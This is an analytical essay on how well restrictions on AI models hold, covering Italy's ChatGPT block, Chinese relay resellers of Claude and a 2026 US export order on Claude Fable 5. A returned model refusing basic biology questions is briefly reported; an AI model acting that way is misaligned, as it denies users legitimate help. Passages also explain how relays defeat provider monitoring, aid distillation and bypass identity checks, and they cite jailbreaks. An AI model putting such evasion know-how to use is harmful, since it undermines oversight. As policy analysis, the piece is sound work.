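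People can stockpile open-weight models, and unlike a vape, a copy doesn't run out. Running the largest models takes expensive chips and a lot of power, so a government could try to look for the machines instead of the files. China has tried this with Bitcoin miners since 2021. Its government has few scruples about surveillance, and mining equipment uses enormous amounts of electricity, yet the country still had 14% of the world's Bitcoin mining in 2025.

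## Getting round country limits on AI chatbots

Providers control access to hosted models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which helps to enforce country restrictions but doesn't always stop people from using the models. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. The US companies that make the two chatbots refuse to serve mainland China, but many people there use both anyway.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

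On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. It lifted the block on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used records from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to compare programmers in Italy with others in Austria and France, over 8,000 in all. After Italy's block on ChatGPT, the chance that a programmer there would publish a new version of some software on a given day fell for two working days by about 1.2 percentage points, half the average of about 2.4%. The drop appeared only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Critics of the block often quote this as a halving of Italian programmers' output, but the same people's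 total activity on the site didn't measurably change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. They found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, though these programmers resolved somewhat fewer bug reports and similar requests. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to get something done on GitHub in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed, but the effect then shrank.

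The new paper suggests that ChatGPT's code often contained faults that beginners were slow to spot, or that the chatbot distracted them. It counts programmers as "less experienced" if they joined GitHub in 2017 or later, so some veterans will be in the wrong group. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant the block didn't cover. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Claude as another alternative, but the public couldn't sign up for it until July 2023, and then only in the United States and Britain, according to *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a Chinese history of Claude account bans.

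A similar block would probably disrupt programmers' work much more now than in April 2023, when few people relied heavily on a chatbot at work. 袁 says many Chinese developers can no longer work without Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

Some Italians looked for a way round the block. Google searches for VPNs jumped, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a person's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use and call this evidence tentative. They note that many employers forbid VPNs on work devices. Their data cover only the first four working days and can't be used to estimate how much use continued despite the block. As with X in Brazil, the block ended because the company dealt with the authorities' complaint, so it is unknown whether evasion would have lasted.

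### ChatGPT in scientific papers

Scientists in China, Russia and Iran have had much longer to find ways to use ChatGPT, because OpenAI doesn't allow its use there. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) measured how many of them did so from their writing style.

Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of scientific abstracts written before its launch, then trained a classifier to tell the polished abstracts from the originals. They ran the classifier on about 78,000 preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review, from the 16 months after the launch.

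By August 2023, the classifier flagged about 12.6% of preprints, including 22.3% of those from China and 11.1% of those from countries where ChatGPT was legal. It also flagged 2% to 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT existed. Those must mostly be mistakes, but the error rates were about as low for restricted countries as for the others, so mistakes can't explain the gap.

In the first ten weeks after the launch, use didn't differ significantly between restricted and unrestricted countries. Over the whole period, after adjusting for subject and month, use among biology and medicine preprints was 7.9 percentage points higher in the restricted countries. It was 2.2 points higher in a sample that was mostly computing, mathematics and physics.

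Higher use of ChatGPT by scientists in restricted countries doesn't show that banning it makes them use it more. Over 80% of the preprints from restricted countries were Chinese, so the study mostly compares China with everybody else, and Chinese scientists may want the tool more because many have to publish in a foreign language. The study also wouldn't count an American who uses ChatGPT to write code but not to polish English. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and use was still higher where OpenAI had barred it. That is a better comparison, though scientists in Japan and China may have different pressures to publish quickly.

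The leakage figure depends on what share of Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT if they had been allowed to. Leakage was 100% if that share would have been 22%, and about two-thirds if it would have been a third. It was below half only if scientists would have used ChatGPT on about 45% or more of Chinese abstracts, four times the rate in countries where it was legal. That seems unlikely for August 2023, so the limits probably failed to stop most of this use.

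Chinese alternatives don't explain the gap well either, because the first major one, Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the general public only at the end of August 2023, after the gap had appeared. But other people may have given up sooner than scientists, who are unusually good at solving technical problems and gain a lot from better English. Bao and colleagues have no data on people who aren't scientists.

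### Who keeps Chinese users out

Users in China face two barriers to Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic and OpenAI refuse to serve them, and the Chinese government filters foreign websites and bars firms from offering AI services that they haven't registered and put through a security assessment.

Sources sometimes confuse company rules with government bans. *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, describes China's exclusion from US models as a US government ban. But according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*, the rule against selling to Chinese-controlled companies is in Anthropic's own terms of service. The US government's order of June 2026, which made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from two models, was a separate and much later measure.

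Anthropic enforces its rule fairly actively, but the Chinese government has done much less. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, judged this spring that Beijing wasn't especially motivated to keep Chinese developers from using advanced US models. Sellers of Claude access operate openly on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site, and take payment through WeChat and Alipay, the country's main payment apps.

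A government that restricted AI for safety reasons would be in nearly the opposite position. It would want its own people to stop using a model, and could act against local adverts, payments and offices. The foreign provider might cooperate, as one did in Italy, or it might not. Leakage in China is therefore probably higher than it would be under a determined government with a cooperative provider. The Chinese evidence is less useful for cases where the provider is unwilling, because Anthropic closes accounts that such a provider would leave open.

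### Relay services

Chinese developers usually get Claude through relay services, unauthorised resellers that they call transfer stations. The customer sends requests to the reseller's server outside China, which forwards them to Claude from one of the reseller's accounts and returns the answers. The customer needs no VPN or foreign bank card, which removes most of the effort of getting access.

Some people in this trade supply accounts in bulk, others run the relays, and others buy access wholesale and resell it to individuals. Most handle only one or two steps, so Anthropic can shut down a relay without stopping its suppliers or customers. According to Qian, the customers include professors, students, hobbyists, software companies and people building their own apps.

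These customers have a fairly good substitute in Chinese models, which are legal and often cheap. They want Claude mainly for writing code. In June 2026, US models held the top six places in Artificial Analysis's coding ranking, and the best Chinese model was Alibaba's, according to South China Morning Post's *Leaks and backdoors*. Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it suspects are Chinese rise above normal in the days after a US company launches a new model. It can't confirm the cause, but this is what one would expect if customers particularly want the newest model.

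Two large companies, Ant Financial and ByteDance, got access through cloud services, subsidiaries in Singapore, or VPNs, according to The Decoder, which cites the Financial Times. Resellers have set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), which relays South Korean and US reporting.

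Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code after reports that the tool contained hidden code that could identify users in China. Anthropic called the code an experiment to prevent account abuse and copying, and has since replaced it. An employer can often enforce such a ban more easily than a government can, because it owns the computers and can dismiss employees.

### Why illegal access is cheaper than legal access

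Claude can cost as little as 10% of the official price through a relay, whereas smuggling normally makes a product more expensive. A common rate is one yuan (about 14 US cents) for usage that Anthropic would charge a dollar for. In June 2026, adverts on Chinese short-video sites offered "pure-blood" Claude at 7% of the list price, according to *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), an article in the Chinese news weekly 中国新闻周刊.

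Relays can charge so little partly because providers sell the same service at very different prices. A $200 monthly subscription can cover far more use than $200 spent on individual requests, so a reseller can split one subscription between several customers. Resellers also collect free trial credit, student and corporate discounts, and other people's unused allowances. Some accounts are paid for with stolen bank cards and cost the reseller almost nothing, though Qian couldn't establish how many.

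This makes leakage harder to define. At a tenth of the price, some people will use Claude who would never have paid the full amount. Total use in China could therefore in theory be higher than it would have been without any restriction, which would put leakage over 100%. The relays also wouldn't all close if Anthropic opened to China, because many customers would still prefer the discount.

### What the buyer gets

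A relay's customer can't see which model is answering, so a reseller can charge for an expensive model and pass the request to a cheap one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked how often this happens with relay services, which they call shadow APIs.

The researchers began with code that accompanied papers at two large AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used commercial language models, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched elsewhere for the same web addresses and found 17 such services in the code of 187 papers. Most of the papers were by authors in places such as China where providers restrict access. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the services. Four of the 17 have since closed.

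The researchers tested only three of the 17 in depth, though Qian's account gives the impression that the audit covered them all. They chose these three because they were popular and sold a wide range of models. At each one, they bought access to eight models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, making 24 combinations to test.

To identify each model, the researchers used a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to a set of chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations (45.83%) failed because their answers looked more like another model's. Three more matched the right model but were unusually far from it. One service that claimed to sell GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, gave answers that looked like those of a small Chinese open-weight model. The test was right 96% of the time when the researchers tried it on models whose identity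 they knew.

They also gave the models exam questions and compared the results with those from the official services. The table shows how many percentage points lower each relay scored on average.

| Relay service | Mathematics and science | Medicine and law |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.8 | 17.0 |
| E | 2.6 | 15.7 |
| H | 6.5 | 14.8 |

The largest fall was on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash got 83.82% right through the official service and about 37% through the relays. It passed the fingerprint test at all three relays, so a simple swap to another model doesn't explain the fall. All three gave nearly the same results, so they may have bought from the same supplier or used the same poor settings, but Zhang and colleagues say they can't establish the cause.

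The 45.83% can't be applied to the whole trade, because the three services tested may not be typical of the 17, and the 17 are those that researchers used in published code. The test also predates Anthropic's identity checks and covers none of the company's models. Still, it shows that customers may be paying for something quite different from what was advertised.

### Quality and privacy as part of the price

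Suppose a programmer gets $150 of value a month from a model that would cost her $100 at list price. If she could buy it officially, she would be $50 better off. A relay charges her $10 but half the time gives her a weaker model worth only $50 a month to her. On average she gets $100 of value, so she is $90 better off.

She will therefore keep using the relay unless the risk and trouble cost her more than $90 a month. Even if she could buy from the provider, she would stay with the relay unless the risk and trouble cost her more than $40 a month. These numbers are invented, but they show how a low price can make up for a lot of cheating.

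For many customers, the main remaining drawback is the loss of privacy. The relay's operator can store everything that passes through, including a company's source code. Some Chinese developers say that the cheap access only serves to attract customers, and that the real profit comes from selling these records to people who train AI models. Qian couldn't verify that this happens systematically, though collections of Claude's answers of unclear origin do circulate online. The records could also help fraudsters or blackmailers.

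Cautious companies would probably avoid relays or look for a safer route, since a bank that pastes in its payment software could lose a great deal if somebody reads it. Students and hobbyists have less to lose if somebody reads, for example, a homework question, so they would probably keep using relays, much as people with little money put up with illegal cigarettes of unknown origin.

### Anthropic's controls and what followed

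Anthropic has tightened its controls several times, and sellers and users have responded each time. The table combines the accounts of Qian, 袁 and IANS.

| Date | Control | Response |
|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | Foreign phone number and payment card | Sale of phone numbers and ready-made accounts |
| September 2025 | No service to firms more than half owned by companies from unsupported countries, wherever they operate | Shell companies abroad |
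| April 2026 | Identity document and live selfie for some users | Sale of accounts that have already passed the check |
| October 2026 | New detector for bulk copying of Claude's answers | Users study Anthropic's description of it for ways to avoid bans |

OpenAI made a similar move in July 2024, when it began blocking requests to its programming interface from China and other unsupported countries.

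In early October 2026, users in several countries reported that Anthropic had closed their accounts because they used a VPN. The company had announced no change of policy, according to Jin's Russian report *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* (2026). An updated policy took effect on 12 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that some people lost access after showing a Chinese passport, while others showed one and kept their access. Anthropic had published no totals for identity checks or account closures under the policy.

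The bans look arbitrary to the people affected. One user in China lost a new account a minute after paying for it and got an automatic refund, then got his old account back on appeal. Another did nothing to hide that he was in China, and his three accounts still worked. The uncertainty is a problem in itself, because people don't want to depend on a tool that might vanish in the middle of a project. 袁 quotes one user who decided, after a scare, to stick to relays, which can quietly replace any account they lose.

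Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Users appealed 398,000 times and won about 42,000 times. These totals cover every kind of violation, such as spam and fraud, and a single reseller may hold thousands of accounts. They are evidence that Anthropic is working hard to enforce its rules, but they don't measure how many people in China have stopped using Claude.

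According to Anthropic's filing for its stock-market launch, 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. 袁 thinks Chinese users account for a considerable part of it. But the figure includes other violations and leaves out anyone Anthropic hasn't caught. Relays also pay less than the list price, so their share of the revenue would understate their share of the use.

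Successful enforcement would also be likely to raise gray-market prices. The adverts at 7% of list price appeared two months after the identity checks began, so the checks don't seem to have raised them. But resellers can cover higher costs by substituting weaker models, as drug dealers sometimes dilute their product when supplies are short. The advertised price would then stay low while buyers paid more for the same quality. Checking this would require repeating Zhang and colleagues' audit with Claude included.

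### Supply after Beijing's warning

On 8 June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned the public about relays (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). The ministry was worried about leaks of Chinese data, swapped models, and hidden flaws that could let an operator spy on a developer's computer. It accepted that some operators were legitimate and advised developers to choose authorised ones, without telling people to stop using relays.

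The trade was still going in late August. Over eight days, the US security company Team Cymru watched a group of 304 relays on servers in the United States and saw more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connect to them, according to Markovic (2026), *80,000 relay servers help users in China*. The company had by then confirmed 10,867 relays in all, and the count later passed 80,000.

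That number counts relays, which are servers. One business can run many of them, and some developers run one just for themselves. The group of 304 had about 13 addresses per relay. At that rate, 80,000 relays would serve about a million addresses, but the company probably picked a group with plenty of traffic. The number of addresses also differs from the number of people, since a whole office may share one address.

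Relays would be hard to shut down by pressuring hosting companies. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, none with more than about 11% of the relays. Nearly all ran one of two free programs, so a seller who loses a server can set up another without much expertise.

Later reports also describe a busy market. In October, IANS relayed a report of tens of thousands of resellers across China, including six of the 30 companies in one Beijing office building. In November, Chainalysis reported that 40 of the 100 relay services it surveyed accepted cryptocurrency, which is harder for either government to block than a bank payment. The trade clearly continued after the warning, but none of these sources has a comparable count from before June, so they don't show whether the warning had any effect.

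### What the provider can no longer see

A provider that serves its customers directly can connect each request to an account and, if it checks identity, to a person. When requests come through a relay, the provider sees only the relay, so it can't tell where the user is or which requests come from the same person.

Qian goes further and says that the relay's operator controls how the model runs for these users. That is true when the operator swaps in another model on its own machines. But when it forwards a request to Claude, Anthropic still runs the model, reads the request and can refuse it, so filters that judge a single request should work about as well as before.

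The provider mainly loses the ability to notice a pattern across questions. Some dangerous projects involve many questions that each look harmless. If one person asks them all from one account, a monitoring system may detect the danger. It probably won't if a relay spreads them across 20 accounts and mixes them with strangers' homework and code. Closing one of those accounts may not interrupt the person asking, because the relay switches to another.

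The same weakness helps companies copy a model by distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would hardly stand out next to a busy programmer's use. If the new model is then released with open weights, some of what the restriction was meant to contain becomes permanently available.

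Providers can still detect some of this from the content of requests. Anthropic says that its October detector wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 requests, and that it has closed some accounts within two hours of the copying starting. Outsiders have less evidence. Seventeen of the relays that Team Cymru found sent Anthropic about 58 times as much data as they got back. Team Cymru thinks this could mean large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't read the requests, and coding tools also send long files and get short answers.

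Relays might also change how dangerous the answers are. Zhang and colleagues tried tricks that get models to answer harmful requests, and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. With one trick, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through the official service and about 0.67 through the relays. With another, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 officially and 0.04 through one relay. A weaker model may be worse at harmful tasks as well as useful ones, so a relay isn't always more dangerous than the official service.

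Identity checks are meant to restore the link between a request and a person, but the person who passes the check may not be the user. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to complete the checks for a reseller's accounts. A similar trade grew up around Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by scanning their eyes. Scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. A criminal who obtains the same documents and selfies could use them to open bank accounts or apply for loans, and the police would look for the person in the photograph.

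## The eighteen-day shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

A relay can resell a hosted model only while the provider is serving someone. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped serving Claude Fable 5, its best public model, to all users because the US government had ordered it to cut off foreigners. This is the closest case to a government withdrawing a frontier model from public use on safety grounds.

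| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic switches both models off |
| 16 June | The Chinese company Z.ai releases an open-weight model, GLM-5.2 |
| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the order |
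| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### The order and Anthropic's objection

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use AI to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone, with extra filters to block requests that look like hacking.

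The order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on a Friday. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign person in the world, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Foreigners with lawful US residence were exempt.

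The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about how serious this was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes routine defensive work that many weaker models could do. All eight of the other models the company tested could produce the exploit, including one of its own small models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Amazon would not discuss the details, so outsiders can't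 easily tell who is right. If Anthropic is right, the order removed very little danger.

Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that no company can make a model immune to every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

The company obeyed the order anyway. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. A restriction on some users therefore became a complete ban.

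### Why evasion hardly mattered

VPNs couldn't restore access because the provider wasn't serving any country. Relays had no working model to send requests to, so any relay still selling "Fable 5" during the shutdown must have been selling something else. Nobody is known to have had a stolen copy of the model. Leakage was therefore close to zero, which was not the case for any other popular product considered so far.

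No other country had asked for the order, but it applied worldwide because the US government had authority over the only supplier. A British order would have left Fable 5 available to Americans, and some British users would have found a way to access it.

Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business, but Fable 5 kept working for more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute, and it answered until 9:59pm.

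Some organisations also kept access to an older model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to about 200 organisations from April. The network company Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed that they could still use it. Neither was evading the order, which named only the two newer models. Anthropic had invited the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to join the programme, but told it after the order that it would not get access. Mythos Preview is a very capable hacking tool, so the order left some of the hazard in place, though in the hands of vetted customers.

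### Where the users went

Almost no one could still use Fable 5 during the shutdown, so nearly all its users either switched to another model or went without. The best public data on switching come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models from different companies through one account. *Quantitative Analysis*, an article on the shutdown, calculates each company's weekly share of the text that users sent to models through OpenRouter.

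| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |

The figures only weakly support the article's conclusion that GLM took most of the 3.1 percentage points that Anthropic lost after its launch week. MiniMax, a Chinese company that the order didn't affect, lost 4.3 points over the same two weeks. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the week after the order, and a strong new model would have taken customers from its competitors even if Fable 5 had stayed on sale.

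The daily figures also suggest that the release caused the jump in GLM use. In the three days after the order, a weekend and a Monday, use of the previous model, GLM-5.1, was below its usual level of about 63 billion tokens a day. (Providers measure and charge for use in tokens, which are words or parts of words.) GLM traffic jumped only on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. Some of the people who then tried it may have done so because they had lost Fable 5, but they can't be identified from the data.

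The zeros in the table are also misleading, because they seem to leave out GLM-5.1. Adding it back from the daily figures still shows a large rise in GLM's share of traffic, from about 1.3% in the week of the order to about 7% at the end of June.

Anthropic's share fell partly because the platform was growing. The amount of text that developers sent to Anthropic's models fell by only about 5% between the launch week and the last week of June, and was still more than a fifth higher than in the week before the launch. Most people who lost Fable 5 could easily switch to another Anthropic model. Willison's script ended with an error message recommending Opus 4.8, the company's next-best public model, which the order didn't cover.

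OpenRouter's users are also unusual because they are mostly developers, many of whom can change models by editing one setting, and many were already using cheap Chinese models. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of the order all came from Chinese companies. The data leave out Anthropic subscribers who use its app, and these subscribers probably switched companies less often.

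Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it was shut down, too short a time for people to get attached to it or for most companies to build it into their work.

### How good the open-weight substitutes were

GLM-5.2 was much cheaper than Fable 5. Anthropic charged $50 for a million tokens of output, while Z.ai charged $4.40, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48. Anthropic has since cut the price to $40 for the latest version, Claude Fable 5.2.

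The cost difference per task is smaller, because some cheap models use more tokens to do the same job. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair could solve every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task, about 40% of the $15.17 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. There is no such comparison for Fable 5.

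The US government's testing centre, CAISI, measured how much quality users gave up. The table shows some of the scores, as percentages, from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI did not test Fable 5, so Mythos Preview is the nearest stand-in. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards of the three closed models to measure their full capabilities.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
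|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building working attacks on a browser engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

A student with science questions would hardly notice the difference between these models, but a hacker, or a programmer with a long, difficult job, would notice it a good deal. Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

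GLM-5.2 is weaker than Fable 5 at hacking, but it also has weaker safeguards. It refused most openly malicious requests, but when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building attacks, without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none. In the same week that Z.ai gave away GLM-5.2, whose filters hardly covered this kind of work, the government was withholding Fable 5, whose filters somebody had partly bypassed.

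### The floor under a restriction

A restriction on hosted models can't reduce what people can do below the level of the best open-weight model. The browser-attack scores give a rough idea of that level in June, for somebody able to get past the safeguards. Using Mythos Preview's score in place of Fable 5's, the order lowered the best publicly available score from about 57 to about 41, which was GPT-5.5's score. If the government had withdrawn every other hosted model as well, the best remaining score would have been the 21 of the best open-weight model.

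Using GLM-5.2 takes some money or effort. The model is a 1.51-terabyte file, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026), so most people rent access to it. Its licence lets any company offer it. A government could forbid domestic companies to host the model, which would make it more expensive or harder to use.

The minimum capability available to users rises with each new release. A month after GLM-5.2, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested both models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the test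 doesn't show that the model could break into a well-run company.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on the test and the month. AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's later estimate for GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, shows that this gap hasn't clearly kept shrinking. For general ability, the research group Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

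The gap between closed and open-weight models limits how long a restriction on one hosted model can do any good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model setting a score and an open-weight model reaching it. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, exactly 177 days earlier. So if the government had never lifted its order, open-weight models would apparently still have matched Fable 5's general ability within six months. Their hacking ability may take longer to catch up, and AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the big jump that closed ones made in April.

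Companies that release open-weight models also have some control over the floor. In August Z.ai held back the files of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was short, but Z.ai chose it without a US order.

### What ended the order

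Officially, the danger had fallen. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the Commerce Department had re-evaluated the "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach people who shouldn't have them. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply staff and computing power for joint research.

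The new filter probably made little difference to safety. According to Anthropic, CAISI judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. And although the order was about foreigners, Fable 5 came back for users worldwide. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what the company had changed to keep foreign nationals out. The government did get a more cooperative company. Anthropic's chief executive had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

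Meanwhile, complaints grew. On 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office wrote to Lutnick with questions about this new use of export controls (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that such abrupt removals undercut the government's programme for selling American AI abroad (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Z.ai's shares had risen by more than 30% in a day.

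The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as an export, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a model's answer to a question amounts to handing over the technology. The government might have lost, which gave it another reason to settle.

Users were also angry, and not only with the government. *Quantitative Analysis* followed two online forums popular with programmers and found that anger at the government peaked on the day of the order and then faded. By 2 July, complaints about Anthropic had overtaken it. After its return, Fable 5 passed some ordinary coding requests to Opus 4.8, and subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it before paying extra. *Fable's Return and Fallout* adds that some users found that it refused basic biology questions.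 Programmers on two forums are a poor guide to public opinion, but their complaints show that users can blame a company for the conditions attached to a restricted model's return.

Nobody has published an account of what persuaded Lutnick, so the complaints may well have hurried him, but the settlement with Anthropic seems a better explanation for the end of the order. The department relaxed the order in stages as talks went on, much as Italy and Brazil unblocked ChatGPT and X after the companies met their demands. In the last week of June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, and the wider release came in July. If complaints had defeated the policy, the government probably wouldn't have applied it to a second company that same week.

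GPT-5.6 also caused less disruption because the public had never had it. The government's later agreement with Anthropic follows the same approach of testing a model before release rather than recalling it afterward.

### Mythos 5 for approved organisations

Mythos 5 came back first, but to far fewer people. Lutnick's letter of 26 June let Anthropic serve a list of named organisations and their foreign employees without a licence. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access to the model. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

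This kind of restriction is much easier to enforce than a nationality rule for a public chatbot. Anthropic knows each customer, can check contracts before granting access, and can closely watch the hundred or so accounts. An employee could still misuse the model or share a password, but relays have no open market where they could buy accounts cheaply.

The list did not help the allies who had been using the earlier Mythos model for defence. Organisations in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received access through Project Glasswing. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations and was still working with the government to restore access for the others.

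Some of these countries began to look for suppliers that Washington couldn't cut off. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, wrote in The Batch's *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* that the episode was greatly speeding up such efforts. Sung Kim, founder of the South Korean AI company Upstage, called for his country to become as self-reliant as possible. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for its cyber defences, although the Commerce Department could send OpenAI the same kind of letter.

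## Whether partial evasion defeats a safety rule

The order against Fable 5 had almost no leakage. But if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the order removed very little danger, because other models could do the same work. Conversely, a rule that many people evade can still prevent most of the harm. Premise 4 of the argument about AI, that continued use defeats the safety purpose, may therefore be true for some safety purposes but not others.

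A government might restrict AI to protect its users, prevent a rare catastrophe, limit harm to workers and institutions, or slow the development of dangerous systems.

### Protecting ordinary users

A chatbot can give someone dangerous medical advice or help a teenager hide an eating disorder. The user bears most of this harm, so total harm grows roughly with use. In the earlier example with a free substitute, 78% of the ten million users switched and 22% kept using the restricted product. If the substitute is harmless, the rule removes 78% of the harm, which is a good result for a safety law.

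If the substitute is as harmful as what it replaces, the people who switched are no safer and the rule removes none of the harm, even though leakage is still 22%. If the substitute is half as harmful, the rule removes 39% of the harm.

The 78% is probably too high, because evaders value the product more than other users do and may well use it more. In the example, the 22% who evaded accounted for 56% of the extra value. If harm rises in proportion to that value, the rule removes only 44% of the harm, even if the substitute is harmless. Somebody who talks to a chatbot for five hours a day is more likely than most people both to evade the rule and to come to harm.

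Evaders may also get a worse product, such as a relay service that gives less accurate medical answers. If the 22% who evade the rule suffered twice as much harm as before, the rule would remove 56% of the total harm rather than 78%. But these people made an effort to keep the product, and many governments accept less responsibility for adults who do that than for people who encounter danger by accident.

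### Stopping rare catastrophic misuse

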